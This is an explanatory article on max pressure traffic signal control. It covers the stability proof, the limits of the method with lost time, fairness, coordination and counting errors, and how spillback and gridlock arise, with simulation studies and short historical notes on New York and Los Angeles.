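Adding this inequality over the steps from 1 to $T$ gives the bound on the average. On the left, $V(2)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later value up to $V(T)$. Only the last value and the first remain:

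$$\mathbb{E}[V(T+1)] - \mathbb{E}[V(1)] \le KT - \varepsilon\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[X(t)].$$

A sum of squares is never negative, so the proof can drop $V(T+1)$. Dividing by $\varepsilon T$ and rearranging leaves

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[X(t)] \le \frac{K}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[V(1)]}{\varepsilon T}.$$

The last term depends on the queues at the start and goes to zero as $T$ grows. The long-run average number of vehicles in the network is therefore at most $K/\varepsilon$, which is finite, as the definition of stability requires.

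### What follows from the theorem

The theorem applies to road networks of any layout, including those with loops, so under its assumptions the rule cannot fail in the way the two-station example did. The controllers need no forecast of demand, which Levin counts as an advantage during evacuations and large events, for which engineers have no timing plan ready. Larger random fluctuations increase $K$ and so weaken the bound, but they do not affect stability. An engineer can add an intersection without changing the rule at the others, because each controller uses data only from the roads that touch its own intersection.

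The bound can be very loose. $K$ grows with the number of movements, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks as demand approaches capacity. Halving the spare capacity roughly doubles $K/\varepsilon$. At the edge of the region, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the argument gives no bound. Like any stability result, the theorem leaves open how large the delay and the longest wait will be. Lin proved that, in processing networks with a single bottleneck, max pressure comes close to minimizing the total work waiting for that bottleneck as the load approaches capacity, but city networks can have many bottlenecks at once.

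The best fixed-time plan for a known, steady demand is just as stable as max pressure, so the rule does not serve more traffic than every alternative. With max pressure, though, nobody has to find that plan or replace it when the demand changes.

The proof still works if the controller chooses a phase whose pressure is below the highest, as long as the shortfall never exceeds a fixed amount. The shortfall then goes into $K$, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. Le and colleagues used this freedom to design a version that serves every phase in every cycle, so that drivers see the lights change in a regular order. Each phase gets a share of the green time proportional to $e^{\eta P_\phi}$, where $\eta$ is a setting that the engineer chooses. In the first example, with pressure measured in units of one lane's saturation flow and $\eta$ set to 0.2, the east–west street gets 73 per cent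 of the green and the north–south street gets 27 per cent. A higher $\eta$ gives more of the green to the phase with the highest pressure. With $n$ phases, the average pressure under this rule is never more than $(\ln n)/\eta$ below the maximum, however long the queues get.

They proved that this version is stable for every demand that a fixed cycle of the same length could serve, after subtracting the lost time in each cycle. Their proof also allows errors in the queue counts, as long as the errors are bounded and do not depend on queue length. A detector that misses up to three vehicles at random would meet this condition, but one that stops counting when the queue grows past it would not.

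### The assumptions

The proof applies to the *store-and-forward* model of traffic, in which vehicles wait in a queue, cross during a green light and immediately join the next queue. The table lists the assumptions of the basic version and the purpose of each.

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| Point queues: waiting vehicles take up no road space | A green releases vehicles however long the queue ahead is |
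| Fixed average turning ratios | Each release adds a predictable share to each queue downstream |
| A separate queue for each movement | A driver waiting to turn never blocks one going straight on |
| Known average saturation flows | Controllers can compare phases by the vehicles they would release |
| Accurate counts for each movement | Controllers can calculate the weights |
| No lost time when the phase changes | Every step of green releases the full amount |
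| Random arrivals with a steady average | One fixed plan can serve as the comparison throughout |
| Demand strictly inside the capacity region | The comparison plan has capacity to spare |

Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. Levin explains that the model can account for travel time between signals by splitting a long road into shorter ones, joined by imaginary signals that are always green. Saturation flows may vary randomly if the controllers know their averages, and Wongpiromsarn and colleagues let them change with the weather or traffic conditions. Le and colleagues proved that the controllers do not need to know turning ratios in advance if they have unbiased estimates from recent counts, meaning estimates that are right on average. The true average ratios must still stay constant, but they may not if drivers choose their routes according to the queues they see.

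The separate queues are harder to provide. On many approaches, through and turning traffic share a lane, so one driver waiting to turn can hold up everyone behind. Sharing also makes it difficult to count the vehicles in each queue. *Back-pressure traffic signal control* (2014) calls it a strong assumption that controllers know how many vehicles are waiting for each exit, since drivers only sort themselves into lanes near the intersection.

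Wongpiromsarn and colleagues appear to avoid this problem, because their weights use the total number of vehicles on each road and contain no turning ratios. But their proof assumes that every road always has enough vehicles to fill each movement that gets green, which is awkward because the proof is meant to show that queues stay short. *Back-pressure traffic signal control* treats their controller and Varaiya's as the same algorithm, and argues that the Wongpiromsarn controller implicitly depends on movement counts.

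Wongpiromsarn and colleagues also tested their rule in simulations, using data from detectors at a junction in Singapore. Their rule cut the longest queue by about a factor of ten compared with a simulated version of SCATS, the system that the city used. They then assumed that each road could hold only 100 vehicles. Their rule could handle 1.3 times the current traffic before a queue outgrew its road, while the simulated SCATS could handle 0.9 times. The researchers wrote the simulated SCATS themselves, with settings from a master's thesis, and it may have performed worse than the real system, which was already controlling all of the current traffic.

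Their larger simulation had 14 signalized junctions, 9,330 vehicles an hour and roads that could fill up, which the proof assumes cannot happen. The longest queue under max pressure was about a third as long as under SCATS. Throughout the run, some queues under both systems spilled back onto upstream roads, more often under SCATS.

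## What max pressure does not guarantee

A network can be stable and still have long delays, a red light at every intersection along a main road, and a few drivers who wait most of an hour. The stability proof also assumes that signals lose no time when they change phase. When they do lose time, plain max pressure can fail to keep queues bounded.

### How frequent switching uses up capacity

Suppose two one-lane streets cross, each with 720 vehicles an hour and a saturation flow of 1,800. Each needs green for 40 per cent of the time, leaving 20 per cent spare. The controller chooses a phase every 15 seconds, and each change takes 5 seconds. Both streets lead out of the area, so the longer queue has the higher pressure.

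A street that has just received green discharges 5 vehicles in the remaining 10 seconds of a 15-second step, while 3 more arrive. Its queue falls by 2 and the other street's queue grows by 3. If the queues were nearly equal before, the other street's queue is now longer, so the controller switches at the next step and at every step after that. Vehicles cross during only 10 of every 15 seconds, or 67 per cent of the time, but serving all the arrivals requires 80 per cent. Each queue therefore grows by 120 vehicles an hour.

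The problem persists as queues grow, because a lead of a few vehicles triggers a switch whether the queues hold 10 vehicles or 1,000. In the proof, the time lost to switching removes a share of the service at any queue length, so the loss grows with the queues and cannot be absorbed into the constant $K$. Longer greens would solve the problem, since vehicles could cross for 92 per cent of the time if the signal changed every 60 seconds.

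Hsieh, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Throughput-Optimal Scheduling for Multi-Hop Networked Transportation Systems With Switch-Over Delay*, showed that lost time does not shrink the set of feasible demands at all, since a timing can make its greens as long as it likes. They then gave max pressure a bias towards the phase that already has green. The controller switches only when

$$P_{\text{best}}(t) > (1+B)\,P_{\text{current}}(t), \qquad B = \zeta\, T_S \min\Big\{1,\ \Big(\sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}\Big)^{-\alpha}\Big\}.$$

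Here $T_S$ is the time lost in one signal switch, $\zeta$ is a positive setting, and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The sum covers the weights that all movements at the intersection had when the signal last switched. Negative sums and pressures count as zero.

The table applies this to the crossing above, with $\zeta T_S = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and a controller that now checks every second. With 50 vehicles in each queue, the weights add up to 100 and $B$ is 0.1, so the street at red needs a lead of about 5 vehicles. During a green, the difference between the queues changes by one vehicle every two seconds. Going from a lead of 5 on one street to a lead of 5 on the other takes 20 seconds.

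| Vehicles in each queue | Lead needed to switch | Length of each green | Share of time vehicles can cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 20 seconds | 80 per cent |
| 200 | 10 | 40 seconds | 89 per cent |
| 800 | 20 | 80 seconds | 94 per cent |

Longer queues now produce longer greens, and these queues would stop growing at around 50 vehicles. The required lead must grow without limit, but more slowly than the queues. A fixed lead of 4 vehicles would hold the greens at 16 seconds, which is too short for this traffic. A fixed lead of 10 per cent would lengthen the greens, but the pressure of the phase with green could then be 10 per cent below the highest pressure however long the queues were, so the proof would no longer cover demands near the edge of the capacity region.

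Hsieh and colleagues proved that their rule is throughput-optimal with lost time, but the proof needs one piece of central information, the total number of queued vehicles in the network. That total, raised to a power just below 1, sets the length in time steps of each "superframe". With 1,000 vehicles, a power of 0.99 and one-second steps, a superframe lasts about 16 minutes. At the start of each one, every controller chooses the phase with the highest pressure, even without the lead the rule otherwise requires. For the rest of the superframe, each controller uses only local counts.

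The biased rule was tested in a simulation of six intersections with 5 seconds lost at each signal change. Each main-road entrance brought in 2,400 vehicles an hour, against a limit of about 2,600, and each side road brought in half as many. The number of vehicles in the network kept growing throughout the half-hour run under plain max pressure, and also under a fixed-time plan that standard software had optimized for this traffic. The biased rule kept up with demand as far as 2,600, where its average delay was more than 40 per cent below that of the fixed plan. The test was hard on plain max pressure because the controllers updated their choice of phase every second, so they could spend five seconds out of six changing phase.

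Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Learning the max pressure control for urban traffic networks*, proved the same guarantee for a *switching curve*, under which a signal changes when the best available pressure exceeds the current pressure by $F(x)$. Here $x$ is the total number of queued vehicles, and $F$ is any function that grows without limit but more slowly than $x$. In simulations they used $x^{0.4}$, which rises from about 6 to about 16 as the number of queued vehicles rises from 100 to 1,000.

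Wang and colleagues' proof covers a version that adds up pressures over the whole network and changes all the signals together. This simplifies the proof, but quiet intersections then switch as rarely as congested ones, which can add to delay. They therefore also built a version, without a proof, in which each intersection applies its own curve to its own queues. So neither of the two proofs covers a controller that uses only local data.

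### Long waits on quiet streets

Max pressure can leave a driver at a red light for a very long time even if nobody on the other street is waiting, because its counts include moving vehicles. Suppose a main road carries 1,620 evenly spaced vehicles an hour and takes 20 seconds to drive. Nine vehicles are on it at any moment, all moving freely. A side street with the same saturation flow receives one vehicle every five minutes. If both roads lead out of the area, the side street gets green only when it has more than nine vehicles, so its first driver waits 45 minutes for the tenth to arrive.

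The theorem bounds only the network average, which ten stationary vehicles hardly affect. But Levin, Hu and Odell (2020) report in *Max-pressure signal control with cyclical phase structure* that engineers in Minnesota criticized the rule for its lack of a regular cycle. Drivers expect phases to come in order and complain when a signal seems to skip them, and pedestrians also need a turn to cross.

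Levin and colleagues designed a version of max pressure that keeps the phases in a fixed order. Every phase gets at least one time step per cycle, and the cycle length can vary up to a maximum. At each step the controller either stays in the current phase or moves to the next, choosing by planning one cycle ahead. They proved that each intersection can make this calculation on its own. Their rule accounts for lost time and is stable for every demand that some signal timing with the same cycle limits could serve.

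The cyclic version of max pressure can serve a smaller set of demands than the original. Suppose a signal has four phases, steps of 15 seconds and a maximum cycle of 120 seconds, or eight steps. The other three phases take at least one step each, so the busiest phase gets at most five. Five steps last 75 seconds, of which 5 are lost, leaving 70 seconds of useful green in 120, or 58 per cent. A signal without a maximum cycle could serve a main road that needs green for 65 per cent of the time, but this one could not. The maximum cycle does ensure that no red light lasts as long as two full cycles, or four minutes. In simulations of downtown Austin, the cyclic version performed slightly worse than the original.

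The controller in *Stability and implementation of a cycle-based max pressure controller* (Anderson, Pumir and colleagues, 2018) sets the whole green split once per cycle of 60 to 120 seconds, and its proof requires slightly lower demand than the original proof does. Levin and colleagues point out that vehicles arriving after a fixed cycle starts cannot affect it, and that the engineer has to choose in advance between the short waits of a short cycle and the higher capacity of a long one.

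A *semi-cyclic* rule works like ordinary max pressure, except that no phase may go unserved for more than a set number of steps. Al Asif and colleagues report that in simulations this rule produced less delay than a cyclic version and shortened the very long waits that occur under ordinary max pressure. Nobody has proved that it is stable. Al Asif and colleagues also describe a cyclic rule that skips phases with no vehicles waiting, which had lower average delay than the cyclic rule without skipping but higher average delay than ordinary max pressure.

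Another remedy, proposed by Hao Liu and Vikash Gayah in 2023, is to weight each vehicle by the delay it has built up since entering the road. The nine moving vehicles in the example then count for almost nothing, while a lone driver on the side street counts for more with every second at the red light. The rule's stability also remains unproved.

Any limit on waits reduces capacity, as Hsieh and colleagues note for a maximum green time. If a signal loses 5 seconds at each change and must change at least once a minute, it always loses at least a twelfth of its time. Similarly, in simulations of a rule that forces a pedestrian crossing to open after a set wait, shortening that wait greatly reduced pedestrians' delay but lowered the number of vehicles served.

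### Green waves

Engineers set the offsets along a main road to produce a *green wave*, in which a group of cars passes several signals without stopping. If the signals are 300 metres apart and cars drive at 50 kilometres an hour, each light has to turn green about 22 seconds after the one before.

A max pressure controller does not plan this, because its counts do not show when vehicles will arrive or what the neighbouring signal will do next.

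For example, suppose 12 vehicles leave signal A for signal B, where 8 vehicles on the cross street have just received green. The controller at B counts all 12 as soon as they enter the road. With equal saturation flows and empty roads ahead, its next decision is to give them green, although none of them has reached the stop line. A planner would have let the cross street clear, which takes 16 seconds, and then taken 5 seconds to change the signal, so the light would have turned green 21 seconds after the group left A, just before it arrived.

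Signals cannot raise the network's total pressure by exchanging plans, but doing so may still reduce delay. *Smoothing-MP* (Xu, Barman and Levin, 2024) adds a small amount of coordination to max pressure. When a signal on a chosen corridor gives green to the main-road movement, the next signal adds a bonus to the pressure of the movement that the released vehicles will make. The bonus has a fixed size, so its effect is negligible when queues are long, and the rule stays stable for the same demands as max pressure. In simulations, the rule raised speeds along the corridors, but a larger bonus generally made conditions worse for traffic in conflicting directions.

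Al Asif and colleagues describe two other approaches. The first needs no communication between intersections. It gives fast-moving vehicles more weight on the road leading into the signal, so that an approaching group gets green before it has to stop, and less weight on the road leading out, because they will soon be gone. It also keeps the full guarantee, and in simulations it had less delay than SCATS and four versions of max pressure. In the second, each controller proposes phases for itself and its neighbours, and the controllers must agree on a phase for every intersection they share. This shortened average travel time compared with plain max pressure but needed much more communication.

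### Light traffic and heavy traffic

Ordinary vehicle-actuated signals can do better than max pressure in light traffic. *Intersection Control and MFD Shape* (Salomons and Hegyi, 2016) compared the two in a simulated grid of 16 intersections 400 metres apart. The vehicle-actuated signals had a cycle of at most 120 seconds. The max pressure signals, called back-pressure in the paper, chose a phase every 12 seconds. Each system had three random runs under each of two patterns of rising and falling demand.

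The study plotted the traffic flow in the network against the number of vehicles in it, a curve called the *macroscopic fundamental diagram*. When there were few vehicles, flow was higher under vehicle-actuated control than under max pressure. The highest flows were almost the same, at 686 and 702 vehicles an hour under vehicle-actuated control and 698 and 724 under max pressure, but the controllers differed in how many vehicles the network could hold at those flows.

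| | Vehicles in the network at the highest flow, first demand pattern | Second demand pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle-actuated | 1,281 | 1,378 |
| Max pressure | 1,679 | 1,905 |

Under vehicle-actuated control, flow began to fall with about a quarter fewer vehicles in the network than under max pressure. Vehicle-actuated signals extend a green for a long queue even when the road ahead is full, so the queue cannot move and the cross street waits needlessly. Max pressure subtracts the queue ahead from the queue at the signal and spreads queues more evenly. Salomons and Hegyi think the vehicle-actuated signals did better in light traffic because they switched less often, but did not test this by adding a switching rule to max pressure.

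### Errors in the counts

A controller that counts every vehicle correctly can still make the wrong choice if its turning ratios are wrong. In the first example of the last section, 12 vehicles waited on the north–south street. Those going straight on would join a queue of 8, and those turning would join a queue of 2. With three quarters of drivers going straight on, the north–south weight was 5.5, so the east–west street got the green with a weight of 7. If only a quarter of drivers now go straight on, the correct north–south weight is $12 - (0.25\times 8 + 0.75\times 2) = 8.5$, and a controller that still uses the old ratio gives the green to the wrong street. The error in the weight grows in proportion to the queues ahead, so it does not become harmless as they lengthen.

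Max pressure can keep a phase green when no vehicle can use it, even if its averages are correct. In one case from Al Asif and colleagues' simulation, the first driver in a turning lane wants to enter the leftmost lane of the next road, but that lane is full, so the driver blocks everyone behind. The other lanes ahead are nearly empty, so the average queue ahead is short and the phase's pressure stays high. Turning ratios based on current traffic would reduce the problem by giving the full lane more weight.

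The standard rule requires separate queues for through and turning traffic, which do not exist where the two share a lane. Newer versions count vehicles by lane instead, and two have stability proofs. Al Asif and colleagues still regard shared lanes as an unsolved problem, along with turning drivers who must wait for gaps in oncoming traffic.

Many intersections lack the detectors to count every queue. A controller could instead use data from *connected vehicles*, the vehicles that transmit their position and speed. *CV-MP* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calculates pressure from the time each connected vehicle has spent on its road so far, divided by the time the road takes in free-flowing traffic.

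A sample of vehicles can be enough because max pressure only compares phases. If a fifth of the vehicles on every road are connected, every weight is on average a fifth of its true value, and the ranking of phases stays the same. Uneven samples can change the ranking. If 10 per cent of a queue of 20 are connected and 30 per cent of a queue of 10, the controller counts 2 vehicles against 3 and serves the shorter queue. *Transit-MP* (2025), which extends the method to buses, proves that evenly spread connected vehicles preserve the full set of feasible demands, while uneven shares reduce it.

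Tan and colleagues proved that queues can stay bounded with partial and uneven data if the observations meet a condition they derived. This condition can fail when no connected vehicle appears on a busy movement for a long time, because the controller then cannot detect a queue there. In their simulation of a corridor in Amsterdam, the method reduced delay compared with both vehicle-actuated signals and conventional max pressure at various shares of connected vehicles. According to Al Asif and colleagues, it performed worse when the share was very low or very uneven.

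### Six versions on one grid

Researchers have published dozens of versions of max pressure, usually testing each on a different network. Al Asif and colleagues compared six of them under the same conditions, on a simulated grid of 64 intersections 300 metres apart. Every approach had separate lanes for left, straight and right. Each entrance received 700 vehicles an hour, which used 56 per cent of each intersection's capacity, and each phase change took 5 seconds. They tried seven intervals between decisions, from 6 to 24 seconds, with five random runs for each combination of version and interval.

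The versions differed in what they counted:

| Version | What it measures on each road |
|---|---|
| Original | Number of vehicles |
| Delay | Delay during the last time step |
| Total delay | Delay since each vehicle entered the road, with only the last step's delay for the road ahead |
| Travel time | Travel time relative to free-flowing traffic |
| Capacity-aware | Number of vehicles relative to the space on the road |
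| Position-weighted | Number of vehicles, with more weight for those near the intersection |

All six also received the same three changes. The first set negative weights to zero, and the second set the weight to zero for any movement with no vehicles waiting or no space ahead. The third, used earlier by Liu and Gayah (2022) in *A Novel Max Pressure Algorithm Based on Traffic Delay*, reduced the saturation flow of every phase that did not already have green, in proportion to the time a switch would lose. A switch loses five seconds, so those phases count for a sixth of their normal pressure with a 6-second interval and two thirds with a 15-second interval.

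The interval strongly affected delay in every version, and the best interval differed substantially between versions. For the delay and travel-time versions, delay generally rose with longer intervals. A comparison of two rules at one shared interval could therefore favour either, depending on the interval. The usual theory recommends a step equal to the time a vehicle takes to drive the road, which here is 15 seconds for every version.

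The position-weighted version had the lowest average delay in most cases, and the fewest vehicles in the network when each version ran at its best interval. It would avoid much of the mistake in the green-wave example, because vehicles that had just left A would have little weight at B. It also needs the most data, since the controller must know where each vehicle is along the road. The original and capacity-aware versions performed almost identically, as expected on a grid where all roads have the same length and so the same capacity. They could differ much more on a real street plan with short and long blocks.

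Al Asif and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking. They ran the comparison to show how much results depend on experimental design, and they tested one network at one level of demand. Some versions also differed from their published form. For example, the travel-time rule was designed for signals with a regular cycle but ran without one here.

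## How full roads block each other

The stability proof for max pressure treats waiting vehicles as if they took up no road space. Zhang, Garoni and de Gier (2011), in *A comparative study of Macroscopic Fundamental Diagrams of arterial road networks*, allow 7.5 metres for each vehicle in a jam. At that spacing, a 300-metre lane is full with 40 vehicles. More can then enter only as fast as others leave at the far end, however long the upstream signal stays green.

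### How a queue spreads

Suppose 1,080 vehicles an hour pass signal A and drive along a one-lane road to signal B, where the green is long enough for only 720. The queue at B grows by six vehicles a minute, so it fills a 300-metre road in six minutes and 40 seconds. *Spillback* begins when the queue reaches A.

The road now accepts only 720 vehicles an hour, because B releases no more than that. The approach to A is also a single lane, carrying 1,080 vehicles an hour bound for B and 120 that turn off at A onto an empty street. Drivers who turn off don't use the bottleneck, but they wait in the same lane as those who do. If nine in ten vehicles in the lane are still bound for B, the lane discharges only 800 an hour, and 80 drivers turn off instead of 120. The queue behind A grows by 400 vehicles an hour and fills another 300 metres in six minutes. Spillback then starts at the next intersection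 upstream.

Signal A also wastes green time. At a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour, it had to be green two thirds of the time to serve 1,200 vehicles an hour. The 800 that now get through need only 44 per cent of the time, so for another 22 per cent the light is green but the cars cannot move.

A controller that measures only its own approaches can make this worse by lengthening the green for the blocked queue, as vehicle-actuated signals did in Salomons and Hegyi's grid. If it takes another six minutes of green an hour from a busy cross street, up to 180 fewer vehicles an hour cross from that street, and the blocked approach gains nothing. The cross street can even lose the use of its whole green, because a driver who enters the intersection without room to leave it stops in the middle and may still be there when the lights change.

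Space on a full road also takes time to reach the back, because the cars in a queue start moving one after another. Mazloumian, Geroliminis and Helbing (2011), in *The Spatial Variability of Vehicle Densities as Determinant of Urban Network Capacity*, report that this space moves backwards at about 14 kilometres an hour. On a 300-metre road, a departure at B makes room at A about 76 seconds later, and a green at A is useful only if it is on when the room appears. The 22-second offset of a green wave at this distance can therefore be badly timed for a full road.

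### Four full roads around a block

*Gridlock* is spillback around a closed loop. It occurs, for example, when four one-way roads run clockwise around a city block, all four are full, and the driver at the front of each wants to turn into the next. The signals at the corners cannot help, because whichever phase gets green, the road ahead has no room. It will have none until its own first driver moves, and that driver is waiting for room on the road after that. If each road has a single lane 300 metres long, 160 vehicles are enough to cause gridlock.

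The four roads would stay full even if the controllers had perfect information and no new traffic entered the district. The jam clears only if a driver reverses out or gives up on a turn. If the driver at one corner goes straight on, onto an emptier street, a gap opens and travels backwards around the block, letting one vehicle through at each corner. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, a driver who has waited through six greens because the road ahead is full may pick a new direction. They included this rule so that the model would not freeze.

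Gridlock, spillback and ordinary oversaturation can look alike from inside a car, but they have different effects and end in different ways.

| | Who waits | Traffic served | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversaturation | Drivers who use the overloaded signal | Stays at that signal's capacity | Demand drops and the queue drains |
| Spillback | Also drivers who never use that signal | Falls, because other movements lose green time | Demand drops, and the queues drain from the bottleneck backwards |
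| Gridlock | Everyone in the loop and everyone queuing behind it | Zero in the loop | A driver changes route or backs out |

### New York in 1980 and Los Angeles in 2006

The earliest written evidence of the word "gridlock" dates from 1980, according to Merriam-Webster's *How did 'gridlock' move so quickly?*, although planners may have used it earlier. The Oxford English Dictionary entry quoted by the word historian Barry Popik credits two engineers at New York's traffic department, Roy Cottam and Sam Schwartz. Cottam feared that closing streets in the Theater District would make the whole grid "lock up". The engineers then used the word in the city's plan for a transit strike, and newspapers picked it up.

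New York's transit strike began on April 1, 1980 and closed the subways and buses for more than a week. To limit the surge in cars, the city barred those with fewer than three passengers from Manhattan's central business district, as Untapped Cities' *1980 Transit Strike* (2020) recounts.

In Los Angeles, the cause was sabotage. On August 21, 2006, during a labour dispute, two city traffic engineers broke into the computer system that controlled the signals. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Traffic engineers admit hacking* (2008), they later admitted disconnecting four signal control boxes, and the city needed four days to get the signals fully working again. Automotive Fleet's *Engineers Hacked L.A. Traffic System as Part of Labor Protest* instead reports that they programmed extremely long reds on the most congested approaches. *A Real Life 'Italian Job'?* (Steins, 2007) places the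 four intersections at the airport and in Studio City, Echo Park and Little Tokyo. These places are miles apart, so the queues cannot have formed a single closed loop. The engineers created four separate bottlenecks at intersections they chose for their heavy traffic.

Neither case involved signals that optimized their own intersections. The evidence that such signals can help jam a network comes almost entirely from mathematical models and simulations.

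### Flow in a whole district

Most of these models start from the macroscopic fundamental diagram, the curve that Salomons and Hegyi used to compare their controllers. In light traffic, flow rises with the number of vehicles, because each extra car travels at nearly full speed. Past a certain number, an extra car reduces flow by slowing the others more than it adds to flow itself. Full roads also start to block the ones behind them, and flow falls, eventually to zero.

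J. Godfrey proposed a curve of this shape in 1969, but good evidence for it came only in 2007 and 2008, when Nikolas Geroliminis and Carlos Daganzo published studies of measurements from Yokohama. Readings from single detectors scattered widely, but their averages over the district fell close to a single curve.

Daganzo had already worked out what the falling part of the curve would mean, in *Improving City Mobility through Gridlock Control* (2005), a working paper that preceded the journal article *Urban gridlock* (2007). He treated a district as a reservoir. If $n$ vehicles are in it, $f$ enter per hour and $G(n)$ finish their trips per hour, then

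$$\frac{dn}{dt} = f - G(n).$$

For example, suppose a trip in an uncrowded district takes ten minutes, so that 1,000 vehicles complete 6,000 trips an hour, and that this is the peak. Beyond 1,000 vehicles, the number of trips completed per hour falls in a straight line, reaching zero at 4,000 vehicles. At 2,000 vehicles, the district completes 4,000 trips an hour, so an inflow of 4,000 vehicles an hour keeps the number of vehicles steady.

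This balance is unstable. If 100 extra cars enter, the district completes only 3,800 trips an hour while 4,000 vehicles still arrive. The number inside grows, which reduces the outflow further, and the excess doubles about every 21 minutes. After an hour and a half the district is full and nothing moves. If 100 cars leave instead, and arrivals stay at 4,000 an hour, outflow rises to 4,200 and keeps rising as the district empties. In a little over an hour the number inside falls below the level where outflow peaks, and it then settles at about 670 vehicles, with ten-minute trips.

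Daganzo calls a district subject to gridlock whenever having more vehicles inside means that fewer leave. This definition covers much more than four locked roads around a block, and newspapers often use the word this way.

### Why heavy traffic becomes uneven

The reservoir model describes a district by a single number and so treats congestion as evenly spread. Daganzo, Gayah and Gonzales (2010), in *Macroscopic Relations of Urban Traffic Variables*, asked whether evenly spread traffic would stay that way. They considered a perfectly regular grid of north–south and east–west one-way streets, with a fixed number of vehicles. Some drivers turn between the two directions at intersections. They then simplified the grid to two streets that exchange traffic.

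Suppose each street has room for 160 vehicles and carries its highest flow with 40 on it. Above 40, the flow falls linearly to zero at 160. A fixed share of each street's flow turns onto the other. The table shows three ways to divide 120 vehicles between them.

| Vehicles on the two streets | Flow on each, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 83 per cent and 83 per cent |
| 65 and 55 | 79 per cent and 88 per cent |
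| 100 and 20 | 50 per cent and 50 per cent |

An exactly even split would last, because each street loses as many vehicles as it gains. With 65 vehicles on one street and 55 on the other, the fuller street moves more slowly, so fewer vehicles turn out of it than into it. It keeps filling until the split reaches 100 and 20. The total number of vehicles has not changed, but the flow has dropped from 83 per cent of the maximum to 50 per cent. In light traffic, a split of 35 and 25 evens out, because the fuller street has the higher flow and so sends out more vehicles than it receives.

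If the two streets hold 160 vehicles or more between them, the drift ends with one street completely full. Drivers can no longer turn into it, and everything stops, even though half the road space may be empty. Daganzo and colleagues found that this happens whatever share of drivers turn, as long as some do.

A whole grid behaves worse than two streets because it can lock in many more ways. Daganzo and colleagues simulated a grid with vehicles spread evenly at the start. When the roads were well under a quarter full, they saw no gridlock even in runs of 50 hours. Near a quarter, the grid usually lasted a few hours, and well above that it locked in less than one hour. They also noted that even with only enough vehicles to fill four roads, the simulated grid would eventually lock when all of them ended up around one block, though in a large network with few cars this would take an astronomically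 long time.

Mazloumian and colleagues found much the same in a simulated city centre of 30 by 30 one-way streets with fixed-time signals, where each driver chose at random whether to turn. Congestion gathered in patches even though the roads were identical and the traffic started out evenly spread. With the same average number of vehicles per kilometre, a run could end anywhere between free flow and gridlock. The outcome depended on how unevenly the vehicles were spread, and this unevenness was closely related to the number of completely full roads. When there were more than 30 vehicles per kilometre, flow fell as the run went on. That density is about a fifth of the 140 vehicles per kilometre on a full road, close to the threshold that Daganzo and colleagues found.

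In both sets of simulations, the number of vehicles stayed constant and many or all drivers turned without regard to the traffic, which Daganzo and colleagues describe as a worst case. They also tried drivers who refuse to turn from an emptier street onto a fuller one. Without such drivers, an even split in the two-street example is the only lasting outcome until the streets are a quarter full. If two thirds of drivers refused such turns, it would be the only lasting outcome until the streets were half full.

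There is less evidence from real cities. Traffic in Yokohama was congested at rush hour, but never dense enough to test the prediction of collapse. Zhang and colleagues cite data from Toulouse in which the curve formed a loop because, for the same number of vehicles, flow was lower while the network was emptying than while it was filling. A later analysis explained the loop by the same instability. Daganzo and colleagues cite a model of Nairobi in which traffic broke down at about one vehicle per 40 metres of lane. They attribute this to a few key intersections and a lack of parallel streets, which left drivers with no way around a blockage.

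### What locally adaptive signals change

A signal that gives more green to the fuller street should counteract this drift, because the fuller street then discharges faster. Gayah, Gao and Nagle (2014), in *On the impacts of locally adaptive signal control on urban network stability*, tested signals that divide green time in proportion to the density of traffic on each approach. In moderate congestion, these signals made the network more stable, raised average flow and made gridlock less likely. The benefits grew as the signals responded more strongly to traffic.

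In heavy congestion, the adaptive signals had little or no effect. Suppose both roads ahead of a signal are full, and each can take in only 400 vehicles an hour. Each approach then needs green for only 22 per cent of the time to send that many. Ignoring lost time, a 25–75 split and a 50–50 split both pass 800 vehicles an hour, so the controller can't raise the total by adjusting the split. Rerouting still helped, because drivers who avoided the congested streets let them empty. Gayah and colleagues therefore judged rerouting more robust than adaptive signals.

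In *Combination of Traffic-Responsive and Gating Control in Urban Networks*, Keyvan-Ekbatani, Gao and colleagues (2015) later simulated the centre of Chania, Greece, with more realistic streets. They ran a four-hour rush period 15 times for each type of signal control, and let the simulated drivers update their routes every 30 seconds.

| Signals in the centre | Average delay per kilometre | Vehicles that left the network |
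|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 389 seconds | 12,675 |
| Green in proportion to recent traffic | 294 seconds | 12,913 |
| Simplified SCATS | 351 seconds | 12,801 |

The two adaptive rules cut delay by 24 and 10 per cent, and under them the centre could hold about 750 vehicles before its flow began to fall, compared with 600 under fixed timings. Both rules spread vehicles less evenly than the fixed plan did, so the gains did not come from evening out the traffic. Limiting how many vehicles could enter the centre cut delay far more, to about 200 seconds, even with fixed-time signals inside.

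Zhang and colleagues had a more favourable result for local control. They simulated a grid of 64 intersections under two versions of SCATS and under a rule that lets each signal act alone. The local rule multiplies each phase's share of the vehicles waiting at the intersection by the time since that phase last had green. The phase can get green again once the result passes a threshold. The highest flow under this rule was 10 per cent greater than under SCATS, and it occurred when the network was 34 per cent full, compared with 19 per cent under SCATS. Vehicles were also spread more evenly. However, the conditions were easier than in a city centre. The roads were 750 metres long, so each lane held 100 vehicles, and drivers stuck behind a full road could change direction.

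None of these rules takes account of the queue ahead. In the example of signals A and B, 40 vehicles wait behind A and 40 fill the road in front. A max pressure controller, which subtracts the queue ahead, would give the movement through A a weight of about zero and serve the cross street instead. Gupta, Patil and Vu (2023), in *Simple abstract models to study stability of urban networks*, compared the two kinds of rule and found that those that also use downstream information are better at avoiding gridlock than those based only on the approaches to the signal. They point out that the proofs for max pressure are not conclusive on this point, because they cover only networks with unlimited road space, fixed routes, or signals with no minimum green.

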